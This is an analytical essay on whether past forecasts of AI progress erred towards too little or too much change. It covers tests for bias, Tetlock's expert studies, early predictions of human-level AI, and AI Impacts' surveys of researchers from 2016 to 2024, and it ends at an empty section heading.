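# Status Quo Bias and Change Bias in Past Forecasts of AI Progress

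## What the two biases are and how to detect them

Since the 1950s, researchers, companies and professional forecasters have tried to predict what artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be able to do, how soon people will use them, and how they will affect jobs, growth and law. Many of these forecasts have now come due, and their errors run in two directions. In forecasting, status quo bias is a systematic tendency to predict less change than occurs, and change bias is a systematic tendency to predict more change, or earlier change, than occurs.

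A forecaster can be inaccurate without having either bias, for example by guessing 20 points too high on half of all questions and 20 points too low on the other half. The usual accuracy scores cannot reveal a bias because they ignore the direction of errors. The Brier score, for instance, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who gives 90% to a change that never happens scores 0.81, and so does one who gives 10% to a change that does happen, though their errors are in opposite directions. Overconfidence is also different from either bias. An overconfident forecaster gives ranges that are too narrow, so outcomes fall outside them on both sides.

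### The older meaning of status quo bias

In economics and psychology, "status quo bias" usually refers to choices, not predictions. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) defined it in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* as people's tendency to stick with their current or previous decision more often than their preferences alone would explain. They gave 486 students a set of decision problems. In one problem, some students read that they had inherited a sum of money and had to choose one of four investments. Others read that much of the inheritance was already in one of the four, and that switching would cost almost nothing. Across the problems, students chose an option more often when it was presented as the status quo. Samuelson and Zeckhauser extrapolated from the size of the effect that a candidate who would split the vote evenly as a newcomer would win 59 to 41 as the incumbent. They found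 the same bias in Harvard employees' choice of health plans and in how professors divided their pension contributions. A later replication, *Revisiting status quo bias*, found strong support for the effect in three of the four scenarios it retested.

None of this shows that people underpredict change. A professor can keep the same health plan for twenty years out of inertia and still correctly forecast that its price will double.

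### Tetlock's political experts

The best-known evidence on prediction itself points towards change bias. It comes from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, who collected some 28,000 predictions from about 280 people whose work involved forecasting, including economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists. Tetlock and Dan Gardner recount the study in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Cato Unbound, 2011). The 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* reported the results. According to Collins's notes on the book, a typical question offered three outcomes, such as a government losing ground, holding its position or gaining at the next election, and participants divided ten points among them.

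The forecasters in Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* generally gave too much probability to change and too little to the status quo. According to LeCompte's review of the book, specialists overpredicted change by more than "dilettantes", Tetlock's word for educated professionals answering outside their own field. Those Tetlock called hedgehogs, who explain most things by one big idea, also overpredicted change more than foxes, who draw on many ideas and doubt all of them.

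Simple rules forecast about as well as these experts, and sometimes better. *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, reproduces scores from the book on a scale where the average expert is zero and higher is better. Hedgehogs scored −0.025, random guessing −0.01 and foxes 0.015. A formula that cautiously extrapolated each case's recent trend scored 0.035. According to Tetlock and Gardner's later book *Superforecasting*, as quoted by Life Itself, even the better group of experts "only barely beat" rules such as always predicting no change.

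One reason well-informed people expect too much change, according to Tetlock, is that they are rewarded for predicting it. In Knowledge at Wharton's interview *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, he contrasted the kind of expert television producers prefer, who confidently tells a story about a coming coup in Saudi Arabia, with one who thinks things will probably go on as they are. Imagining scenarios also contributes. LeCompte reports that Tetlock's participants found a scenario more likely after working through it, and that the effect was larger when the scenario involved change.

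A newer and much larger dataset suggests another source, a tendency to believe whatever statement one is judging. Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, gathered 63,130 probability judgments from 1,894 national security officials for *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025). Statements that the officials thought 90% likely were true 57% of the time, a gap of 33 points. Statements they thought 10% likely were true 32% of the time, a gap of 22 points. Friedman also reversed the wording of some questions. In an example from Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025), half the participants judged whether ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram, and half judged the opposite. The two average answers should add up to 100%, and a tendency to accept the statement as written pushes the sum higher. Friedman suggests that this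 tendency may also lead people to overestimate the chances of change in world politics. This matters for forecasting in general, because most forecasting questions are about whether something new will happen, and few are about whether things will stay the same. Most of Friedman's questions were about present facts, but the smaller number about the future gave similar results.

I would not carry Tetlock's result over to AI without some care, [placeholder]

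[Correction: the unfinished sentence directly above is a drafting slip and should be deleted. The section continues here.]

Tetlock's result may partly reflect how the answer options divide the probability, so applying it to AI requires some care. A participant with no idea of the answer spreads the ten points evenly across the options, which puts two thirds of the probability on change. If the status quo holds half the time, this ignorance looks like change bias. Where change is the normal case, as it is for AI test scores, the same ignorance can look like status quo bias.

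A follow-up study, *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023), also found that the direction of error varied with the subject. It scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that reached up to 25 years ahead. The same sort of people, answering in the same format, overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons and underestimated changes to national borders, although the border result was statistically significant only for the five-year forecasts. The samples were small (13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997).

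Many past forecasts of AI progress come from superforecasters or domain experts. Superforecasters are selected for high accuracy in earlier tournaments. Tetlock, who ran a team in one such tournament, gave the name to the top 2% of performers (Econlib 2015). They answered questions such as "Will the euro fall below $1.20 in the next twelve months?", so their record comes mostly from politics and economics. Domain experts are selected for knowledge of the subject, whatever their forecasting record. For example, Tetlock and colleagues counted participants in 1997 as experts on nuclear proliferation if they reported having written about it.

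### Four tests

In a hypothetical example, the best AI system now scores 20% on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks for scoring AI systems. A forecaster predicts that the best score will be 40% in a year, but it turns out to be 70%.

The simplest test is the change ratio, which is the forecast change divided by the actual change. If a forecaster expected a rise of 20 points and the actual rise was 50, the ratio is 0.4. A ratio below 1 means the forecaster predicted too little change, and a ratio above 1 means too much. For yes-or-no questions, the ratio is the sum of the probabilities divided by the number of events that happened. Forty questions at 30% each imply 12 events, so if 20 happen, the ratio is 0.6. Averaging ratios is risky. Forecasts with ratios of 0.4 and 2.5 are equally far off in proportion, but their average is 1.45, which looks like change bias. The median ratio is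 safer across many questions. When the actual change is close to zero, the ratio becomes very large and is not very informative.

Another test is to compare a forecast with a baseline that requires no insight. A no-change forecast of 20% misses by 50 points, while the forecaster misses by 30. In terms of the change ratio, a single-number forecast does worse than the no-change forecast only if it predicts change in the wrong direction or more than twice the actual change. Forecasters who get the direction right but repeatedly do worse than the no-change forecast are therefore overpredicting change. The no-change forecast can also be used to judge the results of a 2022 tournament of superforecasters and domain experts.

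A trend forecast is harder to define because it depends on how one draws the trend. Suppose the benchmark score had risen from 5% to 20% in the year before the forecast. Adding another 15 points gives 35%, so the forecaster who predicted 40% expected a slight acceleration. Multiplying by four again gives 80%, which is higher than the actual result. Extending the trend in the odds of success, a common choice for scores that cannot exceed 100%, gives 54%. The forecaster expected more change than the first trend implies but less than the other two, so saying that somebody "ignored the trend" means little without specifying which trend. Simple baselines like these can be hard to beat. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Grossmann, Rotella et al., 2023) found that social scientists were on average no more accurate than historical means, random walks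 (in their simplest form, a no-change forecast) or linear regressions (a trend forecast).

The percentile test requires a whole distribution from the forecaster instead of one number. Suppose the median forecast was 40%, meaning the outcome was thought equally likely to fall above or below that value, and the forecaster gave a 95% chance to a score below 70%. An outcome of 70% then falls at the 95th percentile. One such outcome doesn't show bias, since even a perfect forecaster sees one at least that high one time in twenty. Over many questions, though, the outcomes of an unbiased and well-calibrated forecaster spread evenly, with a tenth of them in each tenth of the distribution. For quantities that rise with progress, too many outcomes in the high percentiles indicate status quo bias, and too many in the low percentiles indicate change bias. Overconfidence produces too many at both ends.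 For dates, an event that comes sooner than expected lands at a low percentile, so too many outcomes in the low percentiles indicate status quo bias instead. The prediction platform Metaculus collects forecasts as distributions, so they can be tested this way.

Revisions to a forecast can give evidence of bias before the outcome is known. Suppose a forecaster moves from 40% to 48%, then 55%, then 63% over a year. A forecaster who expects next month's number to be higher should raise today's number, so a good forecaster's revisions should average out to zero. A long series of upward moves suggests that the forecaster keeps underestimating the pace of progress.

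Three revisions in the same direction are weak evidence of bias, because if up and down are equally likely, three in a row will agree a quarter of the time. Good revisions also don't have to be equally likely to go up or down. Someone who gives a new law a 30% chance of passing by December should lower that figure every month that it doesn't pass. Ten small cuts in a row are then correct, because the occasional jump to 100% balances them. And if fifty forecasters all revise upwards after the same product launch, they are reacting to one piece of news, so their revisions are not fifty independent pieces of evidence.

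Detecting bias from outcomes requires many forecasts, because a single miss may be bad luck. Friedman gives the example of a general who estimates a 70% chance of winning a battle and then loses. The general may have judged poorly or been unlucky. If forecasts are unbiased, eight or more outcomes out of ten independent questions will land above the forecast median about 5% of the time. With forty questions, the chance of 32 or more landing above it is about 1 in 11,000.

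### What can fake a bias

All four tests take the questions as given, but problems can arise when people write the questions or when they resolve them. Resolution means settling a question by published rules once the outcome is known.

People tend to write questions when change seems near. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledged this. They picked countries that had a past or present weapons programme, or an obvious capacity to start one, and got a rate of change of 12% over 25 years. Adding Iceland and Fiji would have lowered the rate and improved everyone's scores. Bryan Caplan, in Econlib (2005), had made a related complaint that Tetlock's original study left out questions on which experts had reached a solid consensus. With AI, the choice of questions can create the appearance of either bias. If rumours of a launch prompt both the question and the forecasts, a run of launches that never happen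 will look like change bias. Benchmarks are more likely to show status quo bias, because researchers tend to build them where they expect progress and to lose interest in those where scores don't improve. In either case, the bias measured on those questions may not hold for AI progress in general.

"By what year" questions can be even more misleading if only the resolved ones are counted. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives each of a hundred milestones an even chance of arriving within ten years, with the same chance of arriving in each year if it hasn't already. After three years, about 19 milestones will have arrived, all before their median dates. Someone who looks only at these resolved questions will see status quo bias in every one, even though the forecasts were right. Counting the open questions as well corrects the error, because the forecasts for all hundred milestones implied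 about 19 arrivals by then, which matches what happened.

Limits on a scale cause a similar distortion. When a benchmark reaches 100%, no forecast can have been too high, so a collection of solved benchmarks can only contain forecasts that were right or too low. The cap also hides how far off the low forecasts were, since systems may be much more capable than the tasks can measure. If some tasks have faulty answer keys, the real ceiling may be 94%, and a forecast of 99% will look like change bias for a reason unrelated to AI. Probability scales also have limits. Tetlock and colleagues offered their forecasters steps of ten percentage points and told them to round very small chances down to zero. Zeros made up 65% of the judgments, and some must have stood for a 2% or 4% chance that the scale could not record.

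When a forecast is worded vaguely, the direction of its error can depend on who resolves it. A lenient judge would say that "AI will translate as well as a person" came true years ago, while a strict one might say it still hasn't. Tetlock and colleagues use a clairvoyance test, which requires criteria clear enough that a clairvoyant could answer the question without asking what it means. Some of their own questions failed the test, so they rescored disputed cases, such as whether India counted as a declared nuclear power before its 1998 tests, and found that the accuracy scores barely changed. Few collections of AI forecasts include a similar check.

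The hardest problem to fix is that several forecast errors can share one cause. Of the nine border changes in the same study, three involved Ethiopia, two Serbia and two Russia, so the nine were not all independent. AI questions can be even more closely linked, since one new training method may raise scores on dozens of benchmarks at once. By a standard rough estimate, *n* questions whose errors have an average correlation of *r* carry about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. Forty questions with a correlation of 0.5 would carry about as much information as two independent ones, so the one-in-11,000 result above would be weak evidence.

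## Predictions of human-level machines, 1957 to 2014

In a 1957 talk to the Operations Research Society of America, Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, made four forecasts that he shared with his colleague Allen Newell. He first described what computers could already do. According to the text in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), one was designing small electric motors for a manufacturer, another played a fair game of checkers, and a third composed music. Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion (unless the rules barred it), a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, a computer would write music that critics found aesthetically valuable, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of statements about them.

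Only the chess forecast has an exact date of fulfilment. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, after 40 years instead of ten. AI systems have since proved important theorems too, decades after the deadline. The forecasts about music and psychology would fail the clairvoyance test, because Simon didn't say which critics or whose theories would count. Gigerenzer and Goldstein recount that the mathematician Richard Bellman made a similar complaint about the talk in 1958, calling it "irresponsible" to speak of machines that think, learn and create without defining the words. In Rapaport and Simon's email exchange *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998), Simon still called the four forecasts "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again.

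### Simon, Good and Minsky on general intelligence

Simon also predicted that machines would be capable, within twenty years, "of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016), who went back to the original texts of many early forecasts for *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, quotes this one from 1960, which makes the deadline 1980. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an online catalogue, dates it to 1965, which makes the deadline 1985. Machines could not do all human work by either date, and they still can't.

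Muehlhauser thinks the sentence sounds bolder alone than in context. Simon added that people would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face. But people can have a comparative advantage in jobs that machines are also able to do, so Simon was still forecasting complete technical capability, with only partial deployment. He was badly wrong about the capability.

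The mathematician I. J. Good made several forecasts between 1959 and 1970. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or until some time between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he chose 1978 as the year when machines would be designing better machines and science would develop explosively. In 1965 he thought it "more probable than not" that the twentieth century would produce an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. By 1970 his date for that machine was 1994, give or take ten years. In the eight years from 1962 to 1970, his date moved sixteen years later, as one would expect from a forecaster with change bias, although the two forecasts describe slightly different events.

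Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, made less exact forecasts. In 1961 he said that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within his lifetime. The word "may" makes this forecast hard to prove wrong. In 1967 he wrote that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions takes a generation to be thirty years and counts the forecast as false because AI in 1997 was still a set of narrow techniques. That seems fair for 1997, though the verdict for any later year depends on how much of the problem must be solved to count as "substantially" solved.

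### The disputed Minsky quotation of 1970

The most extreme forecast of the period may not be genuine. In the *Life* magazine article *Shaky, the first electronic person*, Darrach (1970) quoted Minsky as saying that in three to eight years there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being", and that it would be a genius a few months after it began to educate itself.

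Minsky denied having said it. According to the histories that Muehlhauser consulted, he wrote a long rebuttal when the article appeared, and in an interview published in 1997 he said the quotation was "made up". Bert Raphael, a researcher who had spent a lot of time with the journalist, said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. The article also misspells the name of its main subject, the robot Shakey, and calls Alan Turing "Ronald". It describes the robot as capable of exploring the moon for months, but Shakey could barely get down a straight corridor.

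Minsky may still have said something like this, and he had good reason to disown the line once it looked foolish. He later remembered agreeing with his fellow AI pioneer John McCarthy that an intelligent machine might take "four to four hundred years", but the earliest record Muehlhauser found of him endorsing that range is from 1981. But the only evidence for the quotation is one careless article, which is too little to count it among Minsky's forecasts, though the Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions lists it under his name as falsified.

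### Cautious researchers and mistaken sceptics

A poll from 1972 suggests that many researchers expected a much longer wait. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, reported how many years 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to the field thought it would take to build a computing system with adult human-level intelligence. By Muehlhauser's reading of the results, 27% expected it within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% in more than 50 years. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, puts the median at 50 years, longer than in almost every later survey.

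The poll seems to have offered no answer between 20 and 50 years, according to *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts. Someone who expected 35 years would have had to round up or down. If the true expectations of the middle group were spread evenly between 20 and 50 years, the median was about 42 years, which points to 2014 instead of 2022. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* adds that it's unclear who ran the poll. Michie offered it only as a sample of opinion because he saw no objective basis for forecasting the field.

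On either reading, the middle respondent was also too optimistic, but by much less than the founders. Simon's forecast of twenty years should have been at least 66, and the poll's forecast of fifty should have been at least 54. A lenient judge might say that today's language models already meet the poll's description. However, the respondents had the advantage of answering in 1972, after some of the founders' deadlines had passed. Muehlhauser concludes that by the early to mid-1970s most researchers had realised how hard the problem was. *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973) likewise described machines as "still remote" from human-level thought. The poll therefore doesn't show what the field as a whole believed in 1957.

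A few people were cautious earlier. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. He also expected little from networks modelled on the brain for a decade or two. But in the same article he warned that technological forecasts are usually too conservative, because people extend a straight line when growth is exponential. At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky bet that a computer of the day, properly programmed, could read printed letters faster than a person. John Pierce of Bell Labs replied, "how long do we have to wait? Will I live so long?" Muehlhauser, who quotes both men, notes that most early AI publications contain no predictions about timing. Sceptics may have had less reason to write about it.

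Other sceptics expected too little progress. In 1961 the librarian Mortimer Taube argued that translation requires intuition, which computers can't have. Computers now translate routinely. The usual example, though, is the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who wrote the report "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence" for the RAND Corporation in 1965. An MIT chess program beat him two years later, and people have cited the loss against him ever since. Dreyfus maintained that he had only described how badly programs played in 1965 and had never said they couldn't improve.

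Muehlhauser judged the report's criticisms of 1960s methods largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons, but he found its language sloppy. Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed by the methods of the time. These claims hold up well as statements about the methods of 1965, but taken literally they rule out everything that computers later did by other methods, which would be an extreme form of status quo bias.

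### Is human-level AI always twenty years away?

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tested some common beliefs about AI forecasts against 257 predictions made since 1950. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with advanced AI, had gathered the predictions from the literature. Ninety-five of them gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range.

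Armstrong and Sotala found little support for the popular theory that forecasters expect AI to arrive just before they die, in time to save them. Only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. They found more support for the joke that AI is always about twenty years away. Of 62 predictions labelled "expert", 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 labelled "non-expert" (39%). Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise had added nothing to the predictions.

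That conclusion rested on a spreadsheet error. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the column Armstrong and Sotala used recorded how someone had arrived at a prediction, not whether that person was an expert, and both men agree. Five people, including Good and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by the forecaster's field. The share of predictions that put human-level machines 10 to 25 years away was 54% among people working specifically on artificial general intelligence, 47% among futurists, 27% among other AI researchers and 13% among everyone else. The data are sparse, but they suggest that who made the forecast did matter, and that people trying to build general intelligence were especially likely to expect it soon.

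Even if forecasts always put human-level AI twenty years away, that would not by itself prove bias. Suppose human-level AI depends on an insight that is equally likely to come in any year. The expected wait then stays the same until the insight arrives. Armstrong and Sotala make a related point with the Riemann hypothesis, which was then unproved. Mathematicians seldom tried to predict when such a problem would be solved, because insights are much harder to predict than steady work. If a median wait of twenty years had been correct all along, there would still have been about a 15% chance of no human-level AI between 1957 and 2012, so its absence is only weak evidence of change bias.

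The evidence is stronger for the earliest forecasters. AI Impacts removed surveys, duplicates and some other entries from the collection, which left 65 predictions. Six of them date from before 1980, and AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* reports that all six gave waits shorter than the overall median of 30 years. This would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time. By contrast, the waits predicted before 2000 were similar to those predicted later.

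### The forecasts that people remember

People usually conclude from this history that AI forecasters always promise too much. Some forecasts made after the 1960s also support this conclusion. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec expected computers with humanlike abilities by around 2010, and in 1993 the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge expected that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence.

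The well-known forecasts are a poor sample of what people believed. Grace counts 63 answers to the question about human-level AI in the 1972 poll, but only 11 other predictions from before 1980 in the original collection. Armstrong and Sotala reduced each survey in that collection to its median, so a survey of dozens of cautious scientists could count no more than one speech by Simon. People who volunteer a prediction in public also tend to name earlier dates than survey respondents. AI Impacts compared similar groups and found a gap of roughly a decade.

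The predictions in the cleaned collection also come from a narrow set of people. Muehlhauser shows that about 70% were made by the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, or people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. Only three were made between 1971 and 1992, although AI had a commercial boom during those years. Muehlhauser finds that the promises of the 1980s were mostly about expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions in a narrow field, rather than human-level machines. Senior researchers at a 1984 panel were already warning that expectations were too high and might end in an "AI winter".

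The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions goes further in the same direction. It sorts forecasts into "closed (falsified)" and "open", with no category for those that came true or for events that happened sooner than predicted. A list like this can show that a particular person was wrong, but not how often forecasters are wrong or in which direction they usually err.

Until human-level AI exists, a forecast of its arrival can be proved wrong only by being too early, so even a complete list of forecasts would reveal only that kind of error. Seven of the 95 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala analysed named a year after 2100. If human-level AI arrives in 2040, those seven will have been at least sixty years too late, but nobody can count them as failures yet.

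## Surveys of AI researchers, 2016 to 2024

Forecasts about narrower tasks can be checked sooner than forecasts of human-level AI, and they can turn out too early or too late. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which AI Impacts has run four times since 2016, has produced many of these forecasts. AI Impacts asks researchers who have recently published at leading AI venues when machines will be able to do particular tasks, from writing an essay to folding laundry, and when machines will be able to do everything people do.

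### How the survey works

In 2016 and 2022 the organisers invited authors from two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. About 21% of those invited took part in 2016 (352 people) and 17% in 2022 (738 people). In 2023 the organisers added four more venues and invited about 20,000 researchers, of whom 2,778 responded, a response rate of 15%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of the 2022 and 2023 surveys. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* (AI Impacts, September 2026) covers a fourth survey, which drew 1,580 respondents in December 2024.

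Respondents estimate when a task will be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to. Half the respondents give the number of years until the task has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half give the probability that it will be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years.

To combine the answers, Grace and colleagues fit a gamma distribution (a smooth curve with two adjustable parameters) to each person's three points. For respondent *i*, the curve gives a probability *F*ᵢ(*t*) that the task will be feasible by year *t*. They then average the curves of all *N* respondents:

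*F*(*t*) = [*F*₁(*t*) + *F*₂(*t*) + … + *F*ₙ(*t*)] / *N*

The headline date is the year in which this average reaches 50%, which can be far from the middle respondent's own date. It can also shift greatly when a few respondents change their answers. Suppose 51% of respondents are sure that a task will take less than ten years, and 49% are sure that it will take more than a hundred. The average passes 50% within ten years. If two in every hundred respondents move from the first group to the second, it passes 50% only after a century.

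### Eleven milestones

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2018) reported the 2016 forecasts, which have had the most time to be proved right or wrong. The later surveys included the same tasks whether or not AI had already done them, and the organisers did not decide which ones it had done. The years of achievement below are therefore judgements, based on the first prominent system that came close to doing the task as worded.

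| Task | 2016 median | First close demonstration | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write simple Python code, such as a sorting routine | 2024 | 2021 (OpenAI's Codex) | Little |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 2026 | 2022 (ChatGPT) | It must also pass plagiarism detectors |
| Translate as well as a fluent but untrained person | 2024 | 2023 (GPT-4) | Quality varies by language |
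| Fake a new song by a particular artist | 2027 | 2024 (Suno and Udio) | Convincing songs, but few tests against one named artist |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2025 | 2020 (DeepMind's Agent57) | It beat recorded scores, not live opponents |
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | 2019 (Pluribus) | It beat top professionals outside the tournament |
| Beat the best players at new Angry Birds levels | 2019 | None by 2019 | Little |
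| Beat the best Go players after only as many games as they have played | 2034 | No clear case | Forecast not yet due |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2022 | No clear case | Robots folded varied clothes by 2024, but slowly |
| Assemble any LEGO set with general-purpose robotics | 2024 | No clear case | Perhaps no lab has tried hard |
| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km of city streets with a two-legged robot | 2028 | 2026 (a robot made by Honor) | The race was 21 km long |

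The survey's Go task required a program that learns from as few games as a person does, so DeepMind's AlphaGo had not met it by beating the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Lee had played perhaps 50,000 games and AlphaGo a hundred million, according to an estimate in the question.

All four of the language, coding and music tasks came early, if one accepts the demonstrations in the table. This fits the common summary that language and games came early while physical tasks came late. Respondents expected the Python task to take eight years and the essay to take ten, but they took five and six. The same kind of language model learned to write code, essays and translations, so the four successes are closer to one or two pieces of evidence than to four.

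Results for games are more mixed. AI reached the Atari milestone about five years before the median forecast and the poker milestone about one year before, but people were still beating programs in the annual Angry Birds contest after the median forecast date of 2019. Results for physical tasks are also mixed. The median dates for laundry and LEGO passed without a clear success, but robots succeeded first at running, which respondents had expected to take the longest of the three. In April 2026 a humanoid robot ran a half-marathon in Beijing in just over 50 minutes, several minutes faster than the human world record. At that pace it would run 5 km in about 12 minutes, faster than any person has.

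A judge who accepts every demonstration in the table would count seven milestones as early, three as late and one as not yet due, which suggests status quo bias. A stricter judge might reject poker because the program never played in the tournament, translation because some languages remain weak, the song because it had no listening test, and the race because it was the wrong length. That would leave three early milestones (Python, essays and Atari), five late ones and three not yet due, which suggests change bias.

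The survey's definition of "feasible" gives some reason to side with the lenient judge. A task can be feasible for years before anyone bothers to do it, so a demonstration shows only the latest date by which it became feasible. Agent57 shows that the Atari task was feasible by 2020, if not sooner. The absence of a robot that can build any LEGO set doesn't show that a well-funded lab couldn't have made one by 2024. The early results are therefore more certain than the late ones, especially for tasks with little commercial value. This explanation is less plausible for laundry, which companies have worked on for years.

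In 2023 respondents gave all but six of 39 tasks at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. Some of those tasks were new. The preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch, or download a language model and fine-tune it (train it further for a particular purpose), without human help. Coding agents could do both by the end of 2025. Respondents were further off on finding and patching a security flaw in a widely used open-source project, which they placed among the latest of the tasks they expected within ten years, after the Go task and the 5 km race. In October 2025 Google DeepMind reported that its agent CodeMender had contributed dozens of security fixes to such projects, though people reviewed them first.

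Comparing the 2016 task forecasts with the later ones can mislead because the fitted curves begin in the year of the survey. A task that AI had done in 2019 would still get a date after 2023, so any task with a 2016 median of 2022 or earlier had to move later, however fast AI had improved. Grace and colleagues found that 15 of the 18 tasks they compared had moved to later dates, but this may not be a correction of earlier change bias.

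### The 13-year shift

In the best-known result, the median forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved from 2060 to 2047 between the summer of 2022 and October 2023. HLMI was defined as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Other respondents to the survey were asked about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

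| Year by which respondents gave | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| a 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| a 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| a 10% chance of full automation of labor | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| a 50% chance of full automation of labor | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

A change in who answered does not explain the shift. In 2023, respondents who had published at the two original conferences and those who had not gave dates for HLMI only about three months apart. Grace and colleagues also tested the shift among respondents who were given fixed probabilities and asked for years, and found it far too large to be sampling noise. After they trimmed extreme answers, the average date had moved 12.5 years earlier (95% confidence interval 7.6 to 17.4 years).

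In the revision test, the neutral result for an event that hasn't happened yet is a slow drift towards later dates. If the expected wait for HLMI had stayed at its 2016 level of 45 years, the median date would have moved from 2061 to 2067 in the 2022 survey and 2068 in the 2023 survey. Instead it moved to 2060 and then 2047, so the expected wait fell to 38 years and then 24.

This suggests that researchers had underestimated the pace of progress, but the evidence is weaker than the number of respondents suggests. Nearly all of the change in forecasts happened between two surveys, and OpenAI released ChatGPT during that interval. The change is therefore closer to one large revision than to thousands of small ones, and one such revision can be correct without showing that the earlier forecast was biased.

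The other dates did not move steadily either. Between 2016 and 2022, the year with a 10% chance of HLMI moved four years later, and the median for full automation of labor moved 26 years later. The full automation median then moved 48 years earlier. The December 2024 survey appears to have moved dates earlier again, since advanced AI is coming "sooner than we thought" according to the subtitle of AI Impacts' report. That would make three revisions of the HLMI median in the same direction, which would still be weak evidence of bias.

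Forecasts for narrower tasks moved much less than the HLMI median. Across the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median forecast moved one year earlier on average, with 21 moving earlier and 11 later. Among these tasks, respondents expected AI to be able to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could solve a long-standing problem in mathematics.

### Two similar questions, 69 years apart

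In 2023 the median forecast was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 2116 for full automation of labor. Taken literally, the two questions should not produce such a gap. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every occupation. Full automation might even come first, because some human tasks aren't part of any job. Yet in all three surveys from 2016 to 2023, the median date for full automation was more than sixty years after the one for HLMI.

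Slow deployment can't explain the gap if respondents followed the instructions. The instructions for both questions were to "think feasibility, not adoption" and to ignore work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury.

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the difference, but they point out two differences between the question sets. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. And before giving a date for full automation, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about such a hard job may have led them to give a later date for all jobs. The word "task" in the HLMI question may instead bring to mind something short and well defined, like the tasks on a benchmark. Different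 people answered the two questions, so few if any respondents would have noticed the inconsistency.

A third question asked respondents how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since they joined it, and how long that had taken. If an area had covered a quarter of the distance in five years, simple extrapolation would put the whole journey at 20 years. The median projection was 19 years. Those years start when each respondent began working in the area, so some had already passed by 2023, when the 24-year wait for HLMI and the 93-year wait for full automation start. The projection is much closer to the HLMI wait, but it has a different starting point and covers only single areas of research, so it can't show which of the other two dates is better.

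The answer format also affects the forecasts. In 2023, respondents who named years for fixed probabilities gave HLMI an even chance within 17 years, while those who named probabilities for fixed years gave it an even chance only after 34 years. This 17-year gap is larger than the shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The format didn't cause that shift, because both surveys used both formats, but it limits what "AI researchers expect HLMI by 2047" can mean, since the date is partly a compromise between the two. The equivalent date for full automation would be decades later.

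### What the choice of average does

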